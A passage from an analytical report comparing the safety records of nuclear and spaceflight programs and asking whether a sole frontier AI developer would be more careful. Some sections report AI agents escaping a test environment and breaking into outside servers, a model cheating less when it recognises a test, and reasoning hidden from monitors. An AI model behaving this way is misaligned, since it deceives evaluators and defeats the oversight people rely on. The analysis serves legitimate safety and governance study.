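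| Space Shuttle | Ariane, for private satellites until 1986 | Promised flight rate; space station deadline | Program managers | Yes | Two crews lost in 135 flights |
| NASA's crewed programs, 2010–2026 | SpaceX for Starliner; China for the Moon program | Wish for two suppliers; dates for a Moon landing | NASA's managers, with separate engineering and safety chains that ended at the administrator | Yes | Starliner returned empty; Artemis II crew returned safely |
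| US Navy reactors and submarines | Soviet navy abroad; none at home | Cold War; shipyard schedules | Naval Reactors; from 1963, SUBSAFE's certifiers | Yes, for *Thresher*'s pipe joints | No known reactor accident; *Thresher* and *Scorpion* sank |

### Did programs take fewer risks without a rival?

Losing a rival did not clearly make either the Manhattan Project or NASA more careful. Each ran first with a foreign rival and then without one, but other things changed at the same time.

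Los Alamos never had a period in which the absence of a rival was the only difference. Work sped up after Germany's defeat, but the war with Japan went on for another three months, and many experienced people left once that war ended. The project's most thorough safety review, of whether a bomb could ignite the air, began in 1942, when its scientists still feared a German bomb but could only do calculations. By the summer of 1945 they had plutonium to handle and a bomb to explode, so their work could hurt people in many more ways.

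NASA lost one crew during the space race, in a ground test, and two more during the shuttle's thirty years. The shuttle was a different machine and flew far more often, so these totals do not show that the agency became more reckless. NASA also had less money in the shuttle years, and funding from the race had paid for some of its good habits. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes the NASA of the 1960s as an agency that valued testing and hands-on engineering and had enough expertise to oversee its contractors. Much of this disappeared with the money, but shuttle staff still inherited a "can-do" attitude and an image of NASA as a "perfect place", which the Board blames for the agency's resistance to outside criticism.

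The longer pauses after fatal shuttle accidents suggest some benefit from having no rival. The shuttle stayed on the ground for 32 months after *Challenger* and almost 30 after *Columbia*, compared with about 20 months for Apollo and 18 for Soyuz. NASA may have felt freer to wait once nobody could overtake it. But these are only four pauses, and their length also depended on what the engineers had to redesign.

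The American and Soviet navies were rivals throughout the Cold War, so the difference between their accident records must have other causes. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, estimated that by 1994 American naval reactors had run for about 3,600 reactor-years, and Soviet and Russian ones for 7,700. He counted 16 reactor accidents on Soviet and Russian ships and none on Western ones, which had run for 4,100 reactor-years. If the risk per reactor-year had been the same for both groups, the chance that all 16 accidents would be Soviet or Russian would have been about one in 900.

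The gap was smaller for severe accidents of every kind, including fires and sinkings, with 2.6 per thousand reactor-years in the Soviet navy and 0.7 in the US Navy. But most Soviet submarines had two reactors, so the gap per submarine was wider. Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better at keeping its accidents out of the news.

Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2014), in *Innovation decision making in high-risk organizations*, compared US and Soviet attack submarines between 1970 and 1996 and found that the US program became highly reliable while it innovated and the Soviet program did not. Oxford University Press' *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* attributes the difference partly to the two navies' positions in the race. The Soviet navy was behind and pushed its designs to the limit, while the US Navy mostly modified existing designs. The Soviet Alfa submarines were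 fast and could dive deep, but they gave so much trouble that the navy retired all but one of them in 1990. The US Navy also had an easier task because it needed its submarines mainly to hunt other submarines, whereas the Soviet navy also needed them to attack aircraft carriers.

These comparisons suggest that removing a rival is unlikely to have a large effect on safety by itself. It may still have a smaller benefit, because the arrival of plutonium at Los Alamos and the budget cuts at NASA could have hidden one.

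### How a deadline takes a competitor's place

Programs without a competitor still hurried when a sponsor's support depended on meeting a deadline. The *Columbia* accident investigation gives the fullest account of how this happens.

In 2001 a task force advised NASA to save money by limiting shuttle flights to the space station to four a year. Planners rearranged the flights, and the Node 2 launch happened to fall on 19 February 2004. By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it, but it then became the test of the agency's credibility. One employee told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they did not know whether missing it would mean "the end of NASA".

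Technical problems then used up the spare time. Managers cut back some tests, planned work over the holidays and arranged to hire a third shift. In December 2002 they told NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, that Node 2 would most likely launch one to two months late, but they kept the February target.

Despite the deadline, NASA grounded its whole fleet in the summer of 2002 over cracked liners in the pipes that fed the engines. But the pause left less time for problems that managers considered routine, such as the foam. To get more time for such a problem, engineers had to show that it was serious, and they often needed that time to find out whether it was. The burden of proof can thus shift to the people who want a delay, even if nobody decides that it should.

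The Potsdam conference put pressure on the Trinity test, much as a possible test ban did on Windscale and Soviet annual targets did on Chernobyl. Failing a sponsor could be as bad for the people in charge as losing a race, as in the earlier launch calculation.

One important difference, however, is that a sponsor can postpone its own deadline, but a government can slow a rival only with the rival's consent. Congress and the White House could have given NASA another six months for Node 2 without seeking concessions from anyone abroad. Sponsors do not control every deadline, though. The British government could have relaxed its own schedule for the hydrogen bomb, but it could not decide when the United States and the Soviet Union would agree on a test ban.

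### Why sponsors seldom moved the date

People in these programs often put the schedule first without being told to. When NASA approved the Node 2 launch date, its managers assumed they could postpone it if necessary. But the agency praised people for each day they saved, and nobody wanted to say, "We can't make that date." Senior managers later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue pressure. The workforce said there had been, and the Board believed the workforce. A sponsor who asked only the senior managers would not have learned of the pressure.

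Sponsors did receive general warnings. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that if 98% of shuttle flights succeeded, there was an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. The following year, a committee set up by the White House wrote that NASA would probably lose another shuttle within several years. Both warnings were reasonable, but they described an average risk that applied equally to every flight, so they gave Congress no particular reason to postpone the next one. The more specific warnings stayed with the engineers, because reviewers at each level shortened the analysis before passing it to the next.

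A sponsor may also have wanted the date to be hard to move. The White House and Congress were using Node 2 to test whether NASA could keep its promises, and an easy extension would have undermined that test.

Postponing a flight does not always make it safer, either. Boeing and NASA repeatedly postponed Starliner's crewed flight, but usually only briefly. Byrne reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's head, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". A single year-long delay would probably have improved safety more than many short delays totaling a year, because engineers could have used it to redesign the thrusters.

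Artemis II is a partial exception, because NASA delayed the crewed flight while it investigated the heat shield damage from Artemis I. Clear physical evidence from that uncrewed flight helped, but such evidence is not always enough. The managers of Soyuz 1 also had clear evidence from uncrewed flights and launched anyway.

### What set the Navy apart

The US Navy's reactor program had an independent safety authority, secure funding, long-serving leaders and a deliberate way of remembering accidents. The shuttle program was weak in all four.

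NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program they were supposed to check. The program bought safety services from NASA's centers, so its budget determined how much checking it got. In Houston, one official held safety posts for the center, the program and headquarters, and he had to give an "independent" assessment of his own work. In 1996 Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, warned that moving control back to Houston would be a "safety issue". He could not stop the move, and he resigned.

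In the Navy, by contrast, a manager who was short of time could not waive the engineers' requirements. After Chernobyl, the IAEA called for similar protection at nuclear power stations. It considered pressure to produce inevitable and wanted an independent regulator to resist it. The regulator would need enough staff and money, the power to enforce its rules, and the government's support.

However, Naval Reactors also develops the reactors it judges, so it is independent of the shipyards and the fleet but not of its own designers. The Atomic Energy Authority judged its own reactors too, and one caught fire at Windscale. But the Authority also had to deliver plutonium and tritium on time, whereas Naval Reactors left the fleet to run the ships. An organization may be able to regulate itself reasonably well if its job is to make a machine work safely and someone else is responsible for what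 the machine produces.

Secure funding probably helped the Navy, but Apollo and the Manhattan Project had plenty of money and still had fatal accidents. The harm from losing money is clearer. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the space station must come out of NASA's budget for human spaceflight. The shuttle was the only other large program in that budget, so its funding had to cover the station's overruns.

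The cuts also shrank the shuttle program's workforce, including contractors, from about 30,000 to 17,500 between 1993 and 2002, and its headquarters staff from 120 to 12. The Navy's long terms for directors and its written records helped it keep what it had learned. But senior people who serve for a long time may end up defending their own old decisions, as the director of the Kurchatov Institute did after Chernobyl.

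NASA's caution after the *Challenger* accident soon faded. In early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, the agency set out to cut the program's costs by 3–5% a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes this to a feeling that NASA had overreacted to the accident and had too many safety inspections. In 1995 a committee led by Chris Kraft, the former head of flight operations, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended a smaller safety organization. NASA's own safety advisory panel replied that this showed complacency that could lead to serious accidents.

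The Navy made the loss of *Thresher* part of its training, but the disaster cannot explain why Naval Reactors was already careful before 1963. Past disasters alone do not make an organization careful, as the Soviet navy's repeated refueling accidents show. Because the Navy had all four advantages at once, its record cannot show how much each one contributed.

### Secrecy and new technology as explanations

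Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference in safety records. The US Navy's reactor program was highly secret and had a good record, while NASA ran the shuttle largely in public and lost two crews. Secrecy within a program probably matters more than secrecy toward outsiders. Oxford University Press lists open communication between the people involved as one reason for the US Navy's success. The staff at Chernobyl, by contrast, knew almost nothing about the earlier accident at Leningrad. But a program can fail even when its staff have evidence of a problem. The shuttle's engineers discussed the O-rings and the foam in formal reviews for years.

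New technology better explains some accidents, including the Windscale fire. Ølgaard found that all nine Soviet naval accidents involving a loss of cooling happened in liquid-metal reactors, early submarines or the first nuclear icebreaker. A navy could expect fewer such accidents as its designs improved.

But five other Soviet naval accidents were uncontrolled chain reactions that happened while the reactor was shut down, during work such as refueling. Ølgaard attributes these to human error and a lack of instruments. Better procedures could have prevented at least some of them without any advance in reactor design. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor also had less excuse than the pioneers at Windscale. According to the IAEA, the Soviet authorities approved the design even though it failed to meet many of their own requirements for nuclear plants.

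How new a program's technology is also depends partly on choice. The US Navy kept to a familiar type of reactor, and being ahead of the Soviet Union made that easier. A program whose sponsor demands something nobody has built before cannot reduce its risks this way.

### How many cases support each pattern?

Windscale, Soviet nuclear power and the shuttle program all have well-documented histories of hurrying without a competitor for the work. Los Alamos also hurried after Germany's defeat, though the United States was still at war. But hurry alone does not separate the programs with bad safety records from the one with a good record, the US Navy's, which also hurried with both *Thresher* and *Scorpion*.

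In all seven cases, somebody knew about at least part of the danger. This is weaker evidence than it seems because accident histories suffer from selection bias.

The evidence that the burden of proof can shift comes mainly from NASA's decisions about *Challenger*, *Columbia* and Starliner. Nikolai Kamanin's diary suggests that something similar happened before Soyuz 1. At Windscale and Chernobyl, the operators went ahead on the night without any recorded argument over whether to stop. Only the NASA cases show safety reforms fading.

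The case for an independent safety authority rests mostly on the US Navy. The Aerospace Corporation's checks on Air Force rockets also support it, but more weakly. The other programs lacked a fully independent authority and most had serious accidents, but many safe programs may have lacked one too.

Two cases, the Soviet navy and Soyuz 1, fit the idea that a program takes its worst risks when it is behind. Both were Soviet, so the risks may have come from how the Soviet state ran its programs rather than from being behind.

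## Whether a sole frontier AI developer would be more careful

A sole developer of frontier AI could arise in several ways, and in most of them it would still have rivals. One company might pull so far ahead that no other could soon catch up. A government might merge its country's laboratories into a single national project. Or several governments might run an international project and ban everyone else from building frontier AI.

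| Form | Remaining rivals | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| A company far ahead | Competitors trying to catch up, at home and abroad | Investors |
| One national project | Other countries' laboratories | The head of government and the legislature |
| One international project, with all others banned | Countries outside the agreement; members that cheat | The member governments |

A company's lead may not last. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind the leaders.

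A national project would race if its leaders feared a foreign project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects that an American project would probably try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, before the country's adversaries do.

Only an international project could have no competitors, and only if the ban worked. Its member governments would still want something from it, such as profits or new medicines, and could press it to deliver.

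### The 2026 debate on nationalization

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the United States is not close to taking over its AI companies, but it describes a "soft nationalization" in which the companies stay private while the government gains more say over them. In June 2026, for example, an executive order set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement for companies to show officials new models before release. China already steers its AI companies through planning, procurement and control of computing power, so it has less need to seize them.

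President Trump said that month that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control. Schneier and Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if financial markets rejected them. The government would then run their research like a national laboratory and limit the resources spent on training new models. Anthropic has since gone public, so that condition does not seem close to being met.

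R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is uneasy about private companies building AI but prefers joint governance to government control alone.

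So far, federal policy has left the companies separate. In September six of them signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitment has no legal force (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

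*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast their models improve. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### How careful are the competing companies?

A national project would probably draw much of its staff from today's AI companies, and they would bring some of their habits with them. Barkett and colleagues describe four ways in which those companies may be drifting toward failure, and only production pressure depends much on having competitors. Another is false assurance from past success, because each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Safety information may also not reach the people who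 decide on releases, since safety researchers work in a different part of the company. And outside oversight is weak, because the companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. NASA had versions of all these problems during the shuttle years, so merging the companies would not necessarily fix them.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge they have no "smoking gun". A company that revises its safety policy may be drifting or learning. They suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but leave that to future research. They also consider AI developers much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, though they doubt awareness is enough.

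Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees think the danger is already serious. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. The sources described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

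OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so readers cannot tell from the article how common these fears are. The article does show that the companies had not released the models their employees feared most.

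OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to judge. Three months earlier, some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident and brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

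The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his work. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. OpenAI has not said publicly what they shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the company had good reason to dismiss them, colleagues who do not know the details may now hesitate to talk to an outside evaluator, as the researchers feared.

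Competition lets unhappy staff leave for a rival, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice suggests. Staff at a sole frontier developer would have no rival to join. A choice of employers would not satisfy every critic, though. Ackerman mentions Jacob Coxon, for example, who quit Anthropic in 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

### What would happen to the race?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that merging Western laboratories would reduce racing among them, but "maybe not a lot". Teams inside the merged project might still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger.

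Competition can also encourage safety. Companies may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers want them. As with hospitals, this last incentive is weak if customers cannot tell which products are safe.

Pooling America's computing power might increase its lead over China and give it time to slow down later. But China might respond by centralizing too, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. Forethought's researchers add that if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause at a critical moment. NASA's difficulty in moving the Node 2 launch date supports this.

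A merger would also leave fewer people with the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The Soviet record partly supports this worry. The Soviet Union had a second reactor design, but that did not lead it to correct the RBMK's faults, which foreign analysts helped to expose after Chernobyl. A national AI project would still face expert critics in other countries, but an international project that banned all others might leave no outsiders with recent experience of building such systems.

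Forethought's researchers say the overall effect of centralizing AI development is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. This objection is separate from concerns about carelessness, since even a very careful project could help a small group seize control.

### The best case for a single project

The strongest reason to centralize is that it could give developers more time. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a separate note that is more favorable to centralization, argues that even a temporary monopoly would let developers slow down when AI begins to speed up its own development. Being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable, because AI systems might by then do much of the safety research. The note's author thinks people could control such systems, or pay them to cooperate,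 even if the systems did not reliably pursue what their developers intended.

A single project could also keep to its own limits more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A government project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a domestic competitor would ignore it, though a foreign competitor still might.

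With a sole developer, it would also be clearer who could order a halt. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after a warning that users might get around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. According to the Cairo Review, companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, with no settled rule about who had the final say.

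NASA's longer pauses after the shuttle accidents offer some support for the argument that a developer without competitors can take more time, but both pauses came after a crew had died. The case for a single AI project depends on the project pausing before a disaster.

The plan in the international note is meant to keep any one country from controlling the project. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and would invite others, including China, to join. Each founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52%.

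However, the note does not list starting a training run among the decisions that need a two-thirds vote. Unless the project's safety policy forbade a run, the United States could apparently approve it with its own votes. The author suspects that Washington would also reject shared shutdown switches. He has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment than he did before.

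### Would officials use the time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, rejects the idea that centralizing development would make it safe. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* argues that a central group could not align AI systems smarter than people any better than separate companies could, because nobody knows how to align such systems. MIRI accepts that a single project would be easier to shut down, but only if its leaders chose to. It would rather campaign for a moratorium directly.

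This disagreement is partly about whether more time would help. If researchers could solve alignment with a few extra years and better tools, a monopoly that provided those years would be useful. If they could not, a careful project would have to stop. The US Navy gave up its liquid-metal submarine reactor, but it had another design that worked. An AI project that concluded no known method was safe would have to give up its main purpose, at least for a time.

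MIRI also doubts that such a project would respond properly to warnings. It describes developers trying one fix after another until a troubling behavior disappears, often without learning what caused it. The problem may then persist unnoticed. A sole developer would have more time to investigate, but its staff might use the same methods.

Even with an international ban on other projects, officials might be reluctant to reject research proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI raise this concern in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry that the head of an international institute might see approving research as part of the job. That person might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades, while scientists promised a cure for cancer if the rules were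 relaxed. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know less about bureaucracies than about AI.

They support the worry with *Challenger* and Chernobyl, where they think people went ahead partly because another delay would have been embarrassing. *Challenger*'s launch had been delayed three times in quick succession, and the Chernobyl test followed three earlier attempts. They suggest that "three delays seems to be the human limit". Embarrassment probably mattered, but two accidents cannot establish such a limit, and NASA and Boeing went through more than 30 launch attempts with Starliner. Also, the 1982 Chernobyl test was carried out and failed, which is different from calling off a test because it looks dangerous.

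In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the Challenger and Chernobyl accidents to argue that disasters can happen even when competitive pressure is low. They were right that neither accident required a race, since the space race had largely faded by 1986 and Chernobyl was a state project with no foreign competitor to beat.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA was trying to fly the shuttle far more often and to win customers from Europe's Ariane rocket, while Chernobyl had to meet output targets and supply a region short of electricity. The two accidents are therefore better evidence that sponsors and customers can create pressure than that disasters happen without it. A sole AI developer would need not only better training and procedures but also someone able to refuse a sponsor who is in a hurry.

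### Rules for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for an American government project, without taking a position on whether the country should have one. Several address failures in the historical programs. Each safeguard's legal basis determines how easily a sponsor could override it.

| Safeguard | Past failure it addresses | Could a sponsor override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any technical employee can halt a training run | NASA staff's right to stop work, which did not exist in practice | Yes, if it is only an internal rule |
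| Developers must show that each major step is safe | NASA requiring engineers to prove danger before *Challenger* | Not the president alone, if a law gives the board the decision |
| A panel resolves staff objections | Thiokol's managers overruling their engineers | Yes, unless a law makes its rulings binding |
| An expert board has binding authority | The lack of an independent safety authority at NASA and in Soviet nuclear power | Congress could change the law; the president could choose sympathetic members |
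| Auditors and a separate team assess the risks | A NASA official assessing his own safety work | Yes, because they could report a danger but not stop the project |

Under the pause rules, an employee would order a pause through one designated person. The project would keep that person away from the model in case the model could manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that someone could misuse this power to sabotage the project, but thinks requiring senior approval would limit the damage.

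The president could also order an immediate halt without the board's approval. Unlike the shuttle program, however, the project could not lawfully resume, even on the president's orders, until the board accepted a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe.

The board would vote before a training run began, after its first stage, and before staff used the model internally or gave it more access to data and computers. A supermajority would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so she expects pauses to be necessary. A sponsor might tolerate the first pause but begin to question the rule after the third or fourth.

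She favors handling staff objections through a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the case. The employee could remain anonymous by speaking through a representative, and could appeal. Anonymity might have helped at Thiokol, where nobody spoke up when NASA asked whether anyone disagreed. It would be harder to maintain in a small team where only two or three people could have known about the problem.

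Existing whistleblower law may not be enough. It protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which an engineer who is worried but unsure about an AI system might not be able to prove. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

The board's binding power is the most important safeguard because most of the others depend on it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board the power to refuse. The AI board's members would still know about foreign rivals, and she concedes that this could affect how much risk they accept.

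Congress could also take the power away, as it did when it exempted the Tellico Dam from environmental laws. Forethought's researchers ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become powerful enough. The international plan partly guards against repeal, because amending its treaty would take two-thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52%, could not remove the safeguards alone, although it might still leave and start its own project.

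## Where nuclear and spaceflight precedents fail to fit AI

Most of the safeguards proposed for a national AI project come from agencies that deal with reactors and rockets. Most of the differences between AI and these machines make a careful organization's job harder, but a few make it easier.

### Learning from accidents

NASA and the nuclear industry made many of their reforms after disasters that were terrible but limited. After *Challenger*, investigators could identify the faulty joint, and engineers could redesign it. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. For example, if an AI system took over the computers that its developer needed to shut it down, people might be unable to investigate the failure or try again.

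Limited disasters also let the public punish the industry. The policy site Just Security cites a statistical analysis that linked Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before. Rising costs and other factors may explain part of the decline. But fear of such a backlash gives an AI developer a reason to be careful only if people could still punish it after the accident.

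AI developers can learn from smaller failures. In its *System Card* (2026) for two models released that September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. NASA's managers, by contrast, often took each safe return as reassurance. But Anthropic still released the models, and small failures are a good guide only if the worst failure would resemble them. A stronger system might succeed the first time it tries to escape a test environment, even if weaker ones were caught.

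Kroll and colleagues think AI is not new enough to need its own theory of safety, and they consider talk of threats to human survival a distraction. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Its developers had looked out for bias, but the program still underestimated Black patients' needs because less money had been spent on them than on other patients with the same conditions. The older lessons about accidents fit this case well because people could find the mistake and correct it, but the case does not show that every future failure will be correctable.

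One danger in nuclear history, the ignition of the atmosphere, would have allowed no second attempt. The physicists at Los Alamos addressed it by calculation, but AI developers cannot yet address comparable dangers that way.

### No theory to set a limit

LA-602, the Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, relied on well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable theory because they train their systems instead of designing each ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that because models are so opaque, "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior".

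Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely how models work internally, which has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

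Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread earlier evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly tangled. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron does may not reveal how the whole system will act in a new situation. The designers of the RBMK reactor knew how water and graphite affect neutrons but still misjudged what the core would do when the water boiled.

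A calculation can also be wrong. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) is not sure that the wartime physicists managed the ignition risk successfully, even though they got the right answer. He thinks the chance of a major error in their work should have been below 1%, yet weapons scientists later made such an error with the Castle Bravo bomb.

Doubt about a safety argument limits how safe anyone can claim a step to be. Suppose a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then one in 1,000, more than 300 times the limit that many accounts attribute to Arthur Compton. For an argument with no tested theory behind it, a 30% chance of a bad mistake might be reasonable, and the risk would then be 3%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a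 safety argument about AI deserves less trust than LA-602 did, even if equally able people write it.

Without a theory, developers also cannot yet make a full safety case for much more capable systems. In this respect, AI is more like the graphite at Windscale, which operators kept heating without knowing how much energy it held, than like the air above the Trinity test.

### Tests that the system can recognize

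An AI system may recognize that it is being tested and act differently than it would in use, whereas an O-ring behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a booster under the same conditions.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside its Mythos 5.2 model and found that in 43% of automated audits, the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much this changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

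A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a version of the same model cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions added that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Testing only with the added instructions would have understated the cheating rate almost fivefold. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

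An AI system can behave differently when tested without anyone having planned it, and its developer may know as little about the difference as the regulator does. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently when regulators tested them, but engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could expose this by measuring emissions on the road.

People took the shuttle's past successes as evidence that it was safe. Its early successes were too few to prove much, but they came from real flights. If an AI system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate in such tests is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence, but that limit may not hold when the system believes that its actions are real.

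Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read what the model writes may catch less.

AI developers have some advantages over NASA, which flew the shuttle only 135 times in thirty years. They can copy a system exactly, run it thousands of times and record its internal activity throughout. Lindsey's team is developing monitors that read this activity directly, though the team does not yet trust them as the main safeguard. If such monitors become reliable, engineers might eventually be able to check an AI system more thoroughly than anyone could check a shuttle.

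### A hazard without a fence

Planners can protect people from a reactor by building it far from towns, but distance would not protect people from AI in the same way. Anthropic, for example, makes Fable 5.2 available to all users, with safeguards against misuse.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, stresses that much of the harm from AI could come after release, when people use a model to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. She cites two other experts who find nothing in the history of nuclear weapons comparable to a model's public release. A developer therefore still has safety work to do after a careful launch. NASA could learn within weeks whether a flight had gone well, but a model's users may keep finding new ways to misuse it for years.

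Keeping a model private does not fully contain it either, because developers use AI in their own work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models helped the company's engineers before their release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, some of which occurred during internal use.

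AI safety staff could come to depend on the system they are checking, a problem that no reactor posed. In September, Anthropic judged that its newest model was still much less capable than its human researchers and engineers, which limited the danger at that point.

A developer that runs a model only in its own data centers can switch it off for everyone at once, but deciding to do so would be difficult. If hospitals and banks relied on the only frontier developer, they might ask it to keep the system running, as the Kiev grid controller asked the Chernobyl plant to keep generating power.

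### How long would a lead last?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 to 1949. A frontier AI developer might be the only one with a new capability for a much shorter time, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by only months.

A six-month lead would be short compared with NASA's pauses. If a developer with that lead stopped for 32 months, as the shuttle program did after *Challenger*, and its rivals kept up their pace, it would be more than two years behind when it resumed. Even a pause as long as Apollo's, about 20 months, would put it about 14 months behind. The developer could spend a few months on a worrying result, but it could not stop for a major redesign without losing its lead.

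Secrecy would probably not extend an AI developer's lead by much. Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the bomb from Los Alamos despite its security. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports that Ord expects the main ideas to leak even under security that tight, and rivals to stay close behind. Ord therefore concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system.

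Governments could try to keep others from catching up by controlling advanced chips, much as they control uranium. This has some promise because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, but Hatz notes in a review that they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent of publishing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A ban could stop people from training new systems, but it could not recall weights that thousands of people had already copied.

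A short lead could still be valuable if AI greatly sped up safety research, as Forethought's case for an international project assumes. But AI might also speed up rivals' research, so a short lead would help only if the leader's systems stayed better or its rivals could not get enough chips.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

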